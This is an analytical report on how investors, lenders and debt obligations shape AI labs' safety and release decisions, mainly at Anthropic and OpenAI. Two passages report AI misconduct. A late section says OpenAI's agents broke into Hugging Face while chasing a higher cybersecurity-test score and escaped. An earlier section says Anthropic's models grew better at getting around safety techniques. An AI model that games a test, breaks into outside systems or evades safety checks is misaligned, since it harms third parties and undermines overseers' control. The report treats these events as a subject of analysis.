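The share price matters less for raising money, at least for now. At $106.45 a share, Anthropic would have to sell 470 million new shares to raise $50 billion. If a delay cut the price by 10%, it would have to sell another 52 million, or about 0.4% of the company. Anthropic has enough cash from the listing that it does not need to sell more shares soon, though a lasting discount would matter more. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the company lower simply because its directors must consider more than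 profit.

Quarterly results show investors how fast a company is growing. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times its revenue a year earlier. Yet Mowshowitz called 45% growth over three months disappointing, and estimated from prediction markets that the news lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts some "brutal" calls with investors if competitors pull ahead. Delaying a major release from the last week of one quarter to the first week of the next would barely change a year's revenue, but it could make one quarter's results look bad.

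### What shareholders can sue over

Shareholders who lose money can sue a company that misled them, whether or not they can vote. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, which could make their alignment harder to measure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

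Such warnings help protect Anthropic in court, but they also make it riskier for the company to get its statements about safety wrong. If it told investors that a model was safe while hiding a test that suggested otherwise, and the model then caused a disaster, shareholders would have a much stronger case. They could also sue if Anthropic knew it would miss an announced launch date and said nothing. The law therefore encourages the company to be honest about dangers and delays, and perhaps to say less about either. Nolan found the warnings extraordinary for a company about to go public, while Mowshowitz thought they played down the danger.

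Listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over how Anthropic's directors balance profit against the company's public purpose. Delaware law normally requires them to own 2% of a public benefit corporation, but $2 million of shares is enough if the company is listed. A fund could sue, arguing that the directors had been too cautious or not cautious enough. Either case would be hard to win, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision and have no personal interest in it.

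### Did investors punish Anthropic's first delay?

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at just over $97, 17% above the listing price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Five days later they closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*), a loss of more than a quarter for anyone who had bought at the opening price.

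On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said the delay could last longer if progress was too slow. The company was also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). They closed up 15.9%, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

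The delay may not have caused the rise. The shares had already gained more than 10% in the previous session, recovering from the fall. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat some encryption, which investors could have taken as a sign of how capable its models were. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours at the time, though in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December it said it had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. The rally continued after the delay was announced. *Anthropic-Aktie mit 56 % Rally in 6 Tagen* (2026) reports that by 3 December the shares had risen 56% in six days.

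The announcement at least did not set off a sell-off. Anthropic also chose to delay even though holders could sell another 606 million shares on 15 December and 5 January, both during the six-week delay. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless its competitors did too, so the delay showed that it was more willing to act alone than the prospectus suggested. But investors could easily dismiss six weeks, especially as Anthropic kept selling its existing models. A six-month delay in which a competitor took its customers would be a much harder test.

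### What OpenAI's wait for a listing changes

OpenAI plans to list in 2027. Until then, its employees depend mainly on tender offers to sell their shares, and its late investors have no easy way to sell theirs. Those who joined the November round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion would lose 20% on paper if the stock market valued OpenAI at $1 trillion, so they have a reason to want fast growth before the listing. OpenAI has a reason to want it too, because listing would release $35 billion from Amazon.

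New models are one way to get that growth. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and picked up after it launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, Deutscher reports. OpenAI's managers could reasonably want another major launch early enough for the prospectus to include revenue from it. If the safety committee objected to that launch, OpenAI could avoid the conflict by listing a few months later, but its employees and investors would wait longer for their money.

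## Can lenders constrain a lab?

Lenders have little say over a lab unless it cannot pay its bills, in which case they could have a great deal. No lender is publicly known to have set conditions on a lab's safety tests or model releases. For now, debt affects labs more through its fixed payments, which make delays more expensive. Anthropic has enough cash to absorb that cost for some time, while OpenAI is less able to.

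### How a lender's interests differ from a shareholder's

An ordinary lender gets back only its loan plus interest however well a lab does, but can lose everything if the lab fails. In the earlier example, the venture fund's managers preferred a hasty plan with a one-in-five chance of success to a careful one. A lender that lent $100 million for a year at 9% would receive $109 million under the careful plan. Under the hasty plan, it would receive $21.8 million on average, assuming a failed lab repaid nothing, and would have to charge 445% interest to match its return from the careful plan.

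Lenders should therefore want a lab to avoid anything that could bankrupt it. Like shareholders, they have less reason to worry about harm to other people, because they cannot lose more than they put in.

A lender's main protections are covenants, the promises a borrower makes in a loan contract. They might require a lab to keep a minimum amount of cash, limit its other borrowing or send regular financial statements. If the lab misses a payment or breaks another important promise, it is in default, and the lender can usually demand the whole debt at once and seize any collateral, the property the lab pledged.

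Lenders often agree to overlook a default in return for higher interest or spending cuts. In those negotiations, a lender could press a lab to release a profitable model sooner or to cut research that earns nothing, and a lab that could not repay would find it hard to refuse. Shareholders, by contrast, have the same votes whether or not the lab is in financial trouble.

### Broadcom's $42 billion of notes

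Anthropic has agreed to pay $125.2 billion over five years to lease computing capacity based on Google's TPU chips. Broadcom has promised to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which could cover about a third of this, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

The notes cover part of the quarterly rent, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so it needs no cash for that part of the rent or for the interest until the notes fall due.

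Rijo found that notes Anthropic issues in normal conditions carry 9% annual interest, while those it issues during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. The table shows how a $1 billion note would grow.

| | 9% a year | 13% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Interest added each quarter | 2.25% | 3.25% |
| Debt after one year | $1.093 billion | $1.136 billion |
| Debt after three years | $1.306 billion | $1.468 billion |

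The three-year figure at 9% is $1 billion compounded at 2.25% a quarter for twelve quarters. Issuing the note during a breach would add about $162 million to the debt over the same period. If Anthropic issued the full $42 billion in equal quarterly amounts over five years, all at 9%, and repaid or converted none of the notes, it would owe about $52.3 billion at the end.

These notes could make it easier for Anthropic to postpone a model. If the delay reduced revenue, the company could cover part of its rent with notes until sales recovered.

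But Anthropic has warned that certain payment or performance defaults could make much of its lease bill due immediately. The same defaults could limit its use of the notes to pay that bill. Together, these effects would be a much greater threat than the 13% rate, which presumably also applies after such a default. Postponing a model would cause a default only if it left Anthropic unable to pay or made it break another promise in the contract.

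Broadcom has some protection besides the rent. In April 2026, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit, and may have to add more. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. At the $83 listing price, $42 billion would buy about 506 million shares, a little under 4% of the company.

Broadcom also has a reason to be lenient. KSL reports that Anthropic should become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027, so forcing Anthropic into a crisis over one late payment could cost Broadcom far more than the payment. But Broadcom may choose a financing partner for the notes, and a partner that doesn't sell chips would have less reason to be patient.

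### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying for its chips?

Much of the other borrowing for Anthropic's chips goes through special-purpose vehicles, companies created for a single deal. The debt belongs to the vehicle, not to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* describes the first of these, which works as follows:

1. Lenders supply roughly $35 billion and owners about $800 million.
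2. The vehicle buys TPU chips from Google and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.
4. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers up to $29 billion. Broadcom can then reduce its loss by taking over the lease or selling the racks of chips.

The amount Broadcom could owe grows as the racks go into service and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. The investment firm Apollo set up the vehicle, holds the shares that take the first loss, and bought some of the safest debt.

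Augment lists the reported size of each layer of debt: about $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes. The table assumes that Anthropic defaults before the vehicle has repaid any of this debt, and that the chips then sell for $15 billion. It also assumes that the A notes are paid first, that Broadcom's guarantee covers only them, and that nobody recovers any more rent from Anthropic.

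| Who provided the money or guarantee | Amount at risk | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of the vehicle | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Holders of B notes | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Holders of A1 and A2 notes | $31 billion | None |
| Broadcom, as guarantor | Up to $29 billion | $16 billion |

Broadcom would bear about three quarters of the $21.3 billion loss. If the chips were worthless, Broadcom would pay the full $29 billion and the holders of the A notes would lose $2 billion. The outcome would depend on the price of used AI chips, which Cape Fear Advisors could not find in any company's filings.

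Broadcom's guarantee weakens the main reason to expect lenders to be cautious. Holders of the A notes need to worry more about Broadcom's finances than about Anthropic's behaviour. Broadcom has a reason to worry about Anthropic, but it also earns money from every new chip it helps to sell.

A second vehicle, announced in October 2026, follows the same pattern on a larger scale. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment. The investment firm Blackstone is providing committed second-lien debt, whose claim ranks behind the first. Broadcom is providing support equal in amount to the first-lien debt, so Blackstone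 has more reason than the banks to watch how Anthropic is doing.

OpenAI may use similar financing. According to a June 2026 briefing headline in The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*, Broadcom would help finance chip deals for both labs with Apollo and Blackstone. Robert Leitao of the bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that this kind of financing was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough revenue.

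### Other borrowers and their lenders

Lenders also finance data centres, xAI's equipment and some of SoftBank's OpenAI shares. The table shows the likely order in which parties would lose money if the lab, or SoftBank in the last row, could no longer pay.

| Type of borrowing | Who owes the money | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bank credit line | The lab | The lab's shareholders, then the banks |
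| Loan for a data centre with guaranteed rent | The data centre's owner | The guarantor, up to its limit, then the owner and its lenders |
| Loan against chips leased to xAI | The owner of the chips | The owner, then its lenders |
| SoftBank's loans and bonds | SoftBank | SoftBank's shareholders, then its lenders |

Under a credit line, a bank promises to lend up to a set amount when the borrower asks. Anthropic included a credit agreement among its listing documents, according to Rijo. Its banks would have little leverage while Anthropic held far more cash than it needed for the year. Banks could have more influence over a lab that was losing money and had to borrow to get through a bad quarter.

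Data centre leases can last much longer than chip leases. Anthropic's lease with the data centre company TeraWulf in Kentucky runs for 20 years and is worth about $19 billion. TeraWulf said it expected an "investment-grade credit" to support the payments, but did not name the company providing it. Google has given similar support for other sites, promising to cover up to $44 billion of rent. A guarantee lets a data centre's owner borrow based on the guarantor's finances, so lenders have less reason to examine the lab's plans.

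The investment firm Valor has $20.2 billion of equipment leases with xAI and plays a similar role to the chip vehicles. If xAI stopped paying, Valor could be left with used equipment, and anyone who had lent against that equipment could lose money next. SpaceX would have a strong reason to keep paying, because Grok needs the computing power.

SoftBank borrowed to make two of its three $10 billion payments to OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI keeps that money even if SoftBank cannot repay its lenders. SoftBank's 13% stake was worth about $163 billion at OpenAI's November valuation, roughly eight times the $20 billion total of those two payments, though SoftBank has other debts.

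SoftBank's lenders have no such contract with OpenAI and cannot demand anything from it. They could influence it only through SoftBank, which may want OpenAI to go public because SoftBank could then sell its shares or borrow against them more easily. A fall in OpenAI's valuation would make SoftBank's debts harder to refinance.

### Do any loan terms mention safety?

The published accounts of Broadcom's notes and the chip vehicles mention rent, collateral, guarantees and defaults, but no covenant about safety tests or model releases. Such a covenant could still exist, because Anthropic redacted large parts of its commercial agreements, and many details of the first chip vehicle come from people describing the deal rather than from a filed contract.

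Ordinary loan covenants could still affect safety decisions. They often require the borrower to obey the law and tell the lender about serious legal problems. If a government ordered a lab to withdraw a model, as the United States did with two Claude models in June 2026, a lender might be able to demand an explanation. If the order badly hurt the lab's finances, the lender might also argue that the lab had defaulted. Such terms would give the lab a financial reason to follow safety laws, but would not stop it from taking risks the law allowed.

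A lender could require a lab to get outside tests before each major release, just as banks that finance ships commonly require owners to keep them insured and seaworthy. But few lenders may have the leverage to insist. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power. If so, a lab that disliked a lender's safety condition could probably borrow from someone else.

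Seizing collateral would be a poor way to control a dangerous model. Broadcom could take over the chip lease or sell the racks, but the published remedies give it no right to Claude's weights and no say over who may use them. Anthropic could keep running the model on chips from another supplier. Broadcom might also rent or sell the seized chips to a less careful competitor.

### How fixed payments discourage delay

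Debt can influence a lab even if no lender asks for anything. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for its computing commitments. It owes rent on chips and minimum payments to cloud companies even when a new model is late.

Anthropic's income is much less certain than its bills. Kahn reports that its computing commitments could reach $750 billion, including chip leases. In June 2026, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, 1.4% of that amount. Business customers who pay by usage supplied about 80% of revenue in the first half of the year. Many can leave with little or no notice, so delaying a release could permanently lose some of them to a competitor.

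Anthropic has tried to reduce this mismatch by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend. These contracts would also make delaying the next model less financially risky, because customers would have to keep paying while they waited.

Anthropic's cash protects it from this pressure in the short term. Even with no revenue, the $248 billion it had after the listing could cover payments at the current rate of $70.7 billion a year for about three and a half years, not counting salaries and other costs. Mowshowitz also found that its business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026.

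If a six-month delay cost Anthropic 10% of its revenue for that period, it would lose $3.4 billion at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter, or about 1.4% of its cash. Fixed payments are therefore a weak excuse for refusing to delay one model by a few months.

Anthropic would find a slowdown lasting several years much harder to afford. If it spent all its cash on the roughly $900 billion of commitments that Zinner counts, it would still need more than $650 billion, or almost ten years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could reduce the bill by cancelling the SpaceXAI contracts, on which it had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, but it would also lose the computing power.

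Rapid growth has made these commitments affordable so far. According to Zinner, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025, and 55% of its revenue a year later. If Anthropic keeps ordering capacity years ahead, it will keep needing fast growth to pay for that capacity. This gives it a reason to oppose a long pause, even if it could easily afford a short one.

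OpenAI had less protection. In 2025, it spent $34 billion and made $13.07 billion in revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Close to half of that spending went to Microsoft. OpenAI's operating loss of $20.92 billion is a better guide to how much outside money it needed than its net loss of $60.4 billion. Roughly $40 billion of the net loss came from items outside the operating business, mainly changes in the value of convertible securities, which used no cash.

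OpenAI's revenue has since risen to about $50 billion a year, so the 2025 loss is only a rough guide to its current position. If it were still losing money at the 2025 rate, the $15 billion it had raised by mid-November 2026 would cover less than nine months of operating losses. A six-month delay that cut revenue by 10% over that period would use up $2.5 billion, a sixth of that money. OpenAI also had funds from earlier rounds, but such a delay could still force it to raise more sooner.

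OpenAI would then have to choose between selling more shares and borrowing. Borrowing could let it avoid selling shares at a low price, but the new debt would add to its fixed payments and make the next delay more expensive.

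## Have investors ever changed a safety or release decision?

Investors helped bring Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023, the clearest public case of them reversing a decision by a lab's board. But that decision was about who should run the company, not about a model, and nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, which probably mattered more. In 2026, some of Anthropic's investors wanted it to settle a dispute over military use of its Claude models, but Anthropic kept the limits it was defending.

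### What would count as influence?

An investor may want something that a lab would have done anyway. An episode is therefore good evidence of influence only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The lab was deciding something about safety or a release.
- A document or credible report shows that an investor tried to affect the decision.
- The lab then did something it would not otherwise have done.
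- Pressure from staff, customers, competitors or governments does not explain the change just as well.

SoftBank's 2025 deadline sped up OpenAI's restructuring. The restructuring changed who received the profits, but the safety committee kept its powers. xAI restricted Grok, but the visible pressure to do so came from governments.

Private influence is much harder to rule out, because investors and labs both have reasons to keep their conversations secret. During the military dispute, one investor said Anthropic had asked it to say nothing (Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*). Britain's merger regulator relied partly on the companies' internal documents, which journalists rarely see, to learn how Microsoft had used its position at OpenAI.

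Suppose investors secretly changed two of a lab's decisions, and reporters had a one-in-twenty chance of learning about each. Both changes would stay secret about 90% of the time, so the lack of known cases would be weak evidence that none existed. If reporters had an even chance of learning about each, both would stay secret only 25% of the time. The public record is therefore better evidence about open disputes, which reporters are more likely to discover, than about private advice.

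Managers may also give up a plan because they expect investors to dislike it, and then there is no conversation with investors to report. Dario Amodei has said that he has "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me" if he proposes even a slight slowdown. He did not say whose capital it was, and he may have meant the whole industry's backers rather than his own company's.

### Who brought Altman back to OpenAI?

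OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

Press reports at the time said Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. They had no votes on the nonprofit's board, which instead chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive late on Sunday. Some investors considered suing, but the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors' profits.

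Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and OpenAI's former president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

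The order of events suggests that employees had more power than investors. The board resisted two days of lobbying by investors, but gave in less than two days after the staff letter. The investors had no votes to use against the board, but the lab could not operate without its researchers.

Microsoft's offer still made the employees' threat more credible, because they could leave together and continue similar work using Microsoft's computers instead of having to find new jobs separately or raise money for a new company. An investor without such computing power could not have made the same offer.

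Employees also had money at stake. Thrive had been preparing to lead a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after he returned. Employees could have signed the letter out of loyalty to Altman or worry about the sale, so it is impossible to tell how many signed because of the money. Thrive could influence employees through the sale even if the board ignored its calls.

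The episode does not show whether investors can influence safety decisions, because the board was not deciding whether to release a model. Its effect on later safety decisions was probably indirect. Directors who consider dismissing a chief executive over safety now know that most of the staff might leave too.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

In autumn 2025, the US Defense Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on the department's use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

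This was a safety decision. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. The bans were only contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

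On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company.

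The lost contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, which was small compared with Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $19 billion. The wider ban was much more dangerous because business customers supplied about 80% of that revenue. Losing a tenth of the business revenue would have cost Anthropic about $1.5 billion a year.

Investors therefore had good reason to want a settlement. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) cited seven people who said that investors had repeated their support in talks with Anthropic's executives while asking for a solution. Some investors also contacted people they knew in the administration. Others were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

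The table combines accounts from Reuters and Albergotti with Mathews' interviews in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (2026).

| Investor | What it reportedly did or said |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Chief executive Andy Jassy spoke to Amodei, but declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up with Hegseth |
| Lightspeed and ICONIQ | Contacted Anthropic's executives; also discussed possible solutions with other investors |
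| J.D. Russell, Alpha Funds | Respected the two bans, but said America's adversaries faced fewer constraints |
| Jacques Tohme, Amerocap | Disagreed with Anthropic's position |
| Alberto Emprin, 3LB Seed Capital | Publicly supported Amodei |
| Patrick Hable, 3 Comma Capital | Said Amodei was right even if the dispute cost Anthropic money |

None of these reports says that a large investor told Anthropic to drop the two bans. Investors could have been asking for a softer tone, a different contract clause or help from the White House. The reported contacts also came after Amodei had publicly refused, when giving in would have been more embarrassing than in January.

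Anthropic kept both bans and sued the government. On 27 August, the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). The Pentagon may still choose another supplier, as MeriTalk noted, so the ruling did not restore the contract.

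Investors who wanted Anthropic to yield had little leverage at that moment because they could not take back the money they had already invested. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) reported that the company had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, half of it in February. But Anthropic still had reasons to keep investors happy, since it was arranging for employees to sell shares and was widely expected to go public.

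Some investors thought employees and customers had more to do with the outcome, telling Reuters that Amodei could not be seen to give in without alienating both groups. OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026) likewise said he risked losing the trust of talented researchers who had joined because of the company's safety promises. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store during the dispute, so even an investor who cared only about profit could see some benefit in standing firm.

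Investors may have affected how Anthropic negotiated, but the company would probably have kept talking without advice from them. When Amodei told a group of investors on 3 March that Anthropic would keep working towards a solution, he had been exchanging draft contract language with the department since December. The department also continued to pursue a deal after announcing the ban.

Anthropic's earlier decision to drop most of the other restrictions did change what the military could do with Claude, but the court's account of the facts does not connect investors with that decision. Anthropic's wish to keep a large government customer is enough to explain it.

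### Why Anthropic weakened its promise to pause

In the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, bases the safeguards for Anthropic's models on their capabilities. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with those capabilities, but the third version removed this binding commitment.

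Anthropic's stated reason was that if it stopped while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and the world might be no safer. It took a similar position in June, when it proposed an international mechanism for slowing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that Anthropic thought a pause would work only if the other leading labs joined and could show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the proposal was a genuine call to slow down.

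The timing only weakly supports the suspicion that investors influenced the change. Anthropic had announced its $30 billion Series G earlier in February, and if investors had made the change a condition of funding, Anthropic would more likely have made it before the round. But it could have promised them the change privately, or made it with the coming stock market listing in mind, since a binding promise to pause would worry some buyers of its shares.

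The dispute with the Defense Department does not explain the change well either. Hegseth wanted fewer limits on how the military used Claude, and dropping a promise about future training did nothing to meet that demand.

Competition and investor pressure are also hard to separate. Anthropic fears falling behind partly because it would earn less and find it harder to pay for computing power. A rival's new model can therefore have the same effect as pressure from shareholders, even if no shareholder asks for anything. The policy change is consistent with this kind of pressure, but it is not evidence that a particular investor asked for it.

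### A delay that went against the market's expected wishes

Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without its competitors. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after listing, it announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

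The prospectus had given investors a different impression. As Mowshowitz read it, the only such step Anthropic would take without its rivals was to let independent evaluators work inside the company. He also concluded that Anthropic's core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to rivals if that plan failed.

Anthropic had slowed down once before the listing. In early September, Fortune (2026) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, calling the company's "temporary pace changes" a good first step. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable by outsiders, rather than decided case by case.

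The listing went ahead on time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had acknowledged that commercial incentives could worsen the dangers of AI. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was very concerned about those dangers, but not enough to delay the listing. Buyers had already paid for their shares by the time Anthropic announced the November delay.

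Anthropic might have waited for that money, but the September slowdown suggests it was willing to act before it had the cash. Announcing the November delay earlier might not have hurt the listing, since the shares rose on the day of the announcement, though other news may explain the rise.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length, although the group thought this slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic is continuing its other research, which can still improve its models and methods.

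The estimate is about when dangerous capabilities arrive and doesn't include the delay's cost to Anthropic. The finished model could still reach customers several weeks late, which might reduce sales.

Anthropic made a second promise that could matter more. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland's group estimated the effect if Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress:

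| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. The waiting period also directly slows the activity that, in Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic had told investors it needed to win. A shareholder worried about competition should therefore object to the wait more than to the six weeks. For now, Anthropic calls the wait an experiment, so the company could drop it if rivals pulled ahead.

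Staff and outside researchers are a more likely source of pressure for the delay than investors. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including some of Anthropic's senior leaders, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. Nolan reported that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices on the day of the listing, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab.

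Amodei presents the delay as part of a longer pattern. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes does not. Both descriptions fit a company whose founders can refuse investors' requests but still need growth to pay for computing power.

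### What followed OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said the industry might have to slow down so society could prepare.

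The break-in is enough to explain the pause, because OpenAI needed to understand why its agents had escaped before it trained more capable ones. An investor who asked for a pause that week would have been asking for something OpenAI already had strong reasons to do.

Investors' later purchases give some indication of how they judged the break-in. In November, they bought OpenAI shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up 47% from $852 billion in March. The break-in may have kept the valuation from rising further. OpenAI had to lower its original target of $1.4 trillion, but this is poor evidence that investors penalized it over safety, because they were selling AI shares generally that autumn.

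In late August, Nvidia, which had promised OpenAI $30 billion earlier in the year, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to a briefing in The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The briefing described the purchase as a way to support open-source AI and counter Anthropic, not as a response to the break-in. But the deal gave Nvidia an unusual interest in preventing another such attack, because once it owned the platform, an escaped OpenAI agent could damage one of its own businesses.

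That would give Nvidia a reason to ask OpenAI to contain its agents better, and OpenAI would hear the request out because Nvidia is a major chip supplier. Nvidia would also have a reason to keep the request private, since a public warning could lower the value of its OpenAI shares.

### Investors who favoured caution

Some investors have supported safety measures for commercial reasons. One who considered Anthropic's 2023 funding round told Mathews that language models would never succeed if people could not trust them. The investor recalled being impressed when Amodei became visibly frightened as he talked about the risks of AI over dinner.

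Other investors cared about the dangers of AI before they bought shares. Many of Anthropic's early backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, led the company's $124 million Series A in 2021.

Early investors like these could have protected Anthropic's safety structure without pressing for a particular decision. One of the two known routes for overriding the Long-Term Benefit Trust required consent from the holders of half the Series A shares. If safety-minded investors held more than half, they could have blocked that route, but not the other.

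Examples of investors supporting an existing limit are easier to find than examples of investors demanding a new one. Hable and Emprin backed Amodei after he had already refused the Defense Department, when he needed allies more than he needed persuading. Their firms were also small investors among roughly 270 listed, so their approval probably mattered less to him than Amazon's silence.

The large strategic investors disagreed about Amodei's September 2026 call for an industry-wide slowdown. Nadella supported it, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken against slowing two days earlier, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

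Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would lose less from a slowdown that covered both than from one that let an outside competitor catch up. Nvidia sells chips to almost every leading lab, so an industry-wide slowdown could reduce its sales to all of them. Nadella's support was still useful to Amodei, but he supported a rule that would bind all the labs. That did not commit Microsoft to back Anthropic or OpenAI if one of them stopped alone.
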